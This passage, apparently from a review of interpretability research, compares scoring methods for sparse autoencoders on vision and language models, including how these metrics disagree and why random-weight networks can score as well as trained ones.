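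This is a serious problem for judging an SAE by its average MonoSemanticity score, although Klotz and colleagues point out that nobody designed the score for that. The encoder's baseline, which is probably high in a collection of only birds, may explain part of the result. The features of an untrained SAE on CLIP also carry some meaning, because they are random combinations of what CLIP has learned.

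The two new measures sometimes disagreed as well. For one common type of SAE trained on CLIP's embeddings of the birds, larger SAEs matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across SAEs trained on COCO, the two measures were almost uncorrelated when several features could match a label and negatively correlated when only one could. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size.

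The edited pictures also have flaws. In a blind check of bird pairs that the automatic filter had not flagged, reviewers rejected 10.7 percent. Features matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone also changed in about 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but they mean that a feature may sometimes respond to an unintended change.

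One of their examples shows the problem with assuming that a network uses the same labels as people. The features matched to "orange upperparts" responded most strongly to four pictures of orange birds, three of which lacked the label because the orange was on the underparts. The matching score counts those three pictures as errors, but the features probably represent orange plumage anywhere on the bird, which is a single, simple meaning.

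### When scores disagree without an answer key

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared scores for vision SAEs where the right answers were not known. They trained three types of SAE on three vision models and three image datasets, giving 27 combinations.

They adapted a score used for language models that measures how well a description of a feature predicts its activation. They divided each picture into a grid of 16 patches and had LLaVA describe each patch. They then gave Google's language model Gemma the descriptions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated a feature, and had it propose a concept. Gemma used this concept to predict the activation of each patch in five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

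The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions in one combination, its average score fell to about −0.01, so the score depends on what the patches show.

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the language model's score with a human score, but only for two features, one for branches and one for water. Sixteen participants gave usable answers. Over 14 pictures, the two scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.87). Branches and water are simple, familiar concepts, so the result is only weak evidence about features for unusual ones.

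The prediction score and the MonoSemanticity score often favoured different SAEs.

| SAE type | Vision model and pictures | MonoSemanticity score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ViT, birds | 0.106 | 0.162 |
| TopK | ViT, birds | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| Matching pursuit | DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.001 | 0.433 |
| Standard | SigLIP, ImageNet | 0.003 | 0.355 |

Across all 27 combinations, the correlation calculated from the published averages is about −0.33. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to show that an SAE is interpretable.

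Part of the disagreement probably comes from their use of the MonoSemanticity score formula from the earlier version of Pach and colleagues' work, which gives units that respond to few pictures a score close to zero. The formula puts the matching pursuit SAEs at a disadvantage, because fewer than 1 percent of their features are active on a patch, compared with about half in the standard SAEs.

Chiaburu and colleagues also used a different outside encoder to score each model's features, with ViT scoring DINOv2's, SigLIP scoring ViT's and DINOv2 scoring SigLIP's. For every type of SAE and every image dataset, ViT's features had the highest MonoSemanticity score and SigLIP's the lowest. The encoders' different baselines could explain this ordering even if the features were equally coherent.

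The prediction score can also be low for a feature that isn't hard to interpret, because the descriptions may omit a property that matters to the feature or the language model may fail to notice a pattern. Without a known answer, it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from each score.

### A network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights allows a different kind of test, because it is known to have learned nothing. Any structure that researchers find in it must come from the data or the network's design. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a control for SAEs on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters.

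Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to each trained model and to versions with random weights. A language model explained 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether the words marked in a passage activated the feature. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. So people or language models can find a feature easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing.

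The features did differ in other ways. Those from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, in both early and late layers. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues propose that random networks largely preserve patterns already present in text, or perhaps strengthen them. If a word has the same representation each time it appears, even random weights will turn it into similar activations each time, which an SAE can find.

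Heap and colleagues cite a contrasting result from chess, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may be less closely tied to rare patterns in the input than word meanings are.

Heap and colleagues did not split neurons or study image networks, but a similar problem could arise when splitting a neuron in an image network. Similar photographs usually produce similar activations in a random network, and therefore similar contributions to a given neuron. These contributions could form clear clusters of similar-looking pictures that correctly describe what drives the neuron. A split could therefore satisfy the upstream criterion even if the network has learned no distinctions. To show that training produced the distinction, a researcher would have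 to find clusters in the trained network that do not appear when the weights are random.
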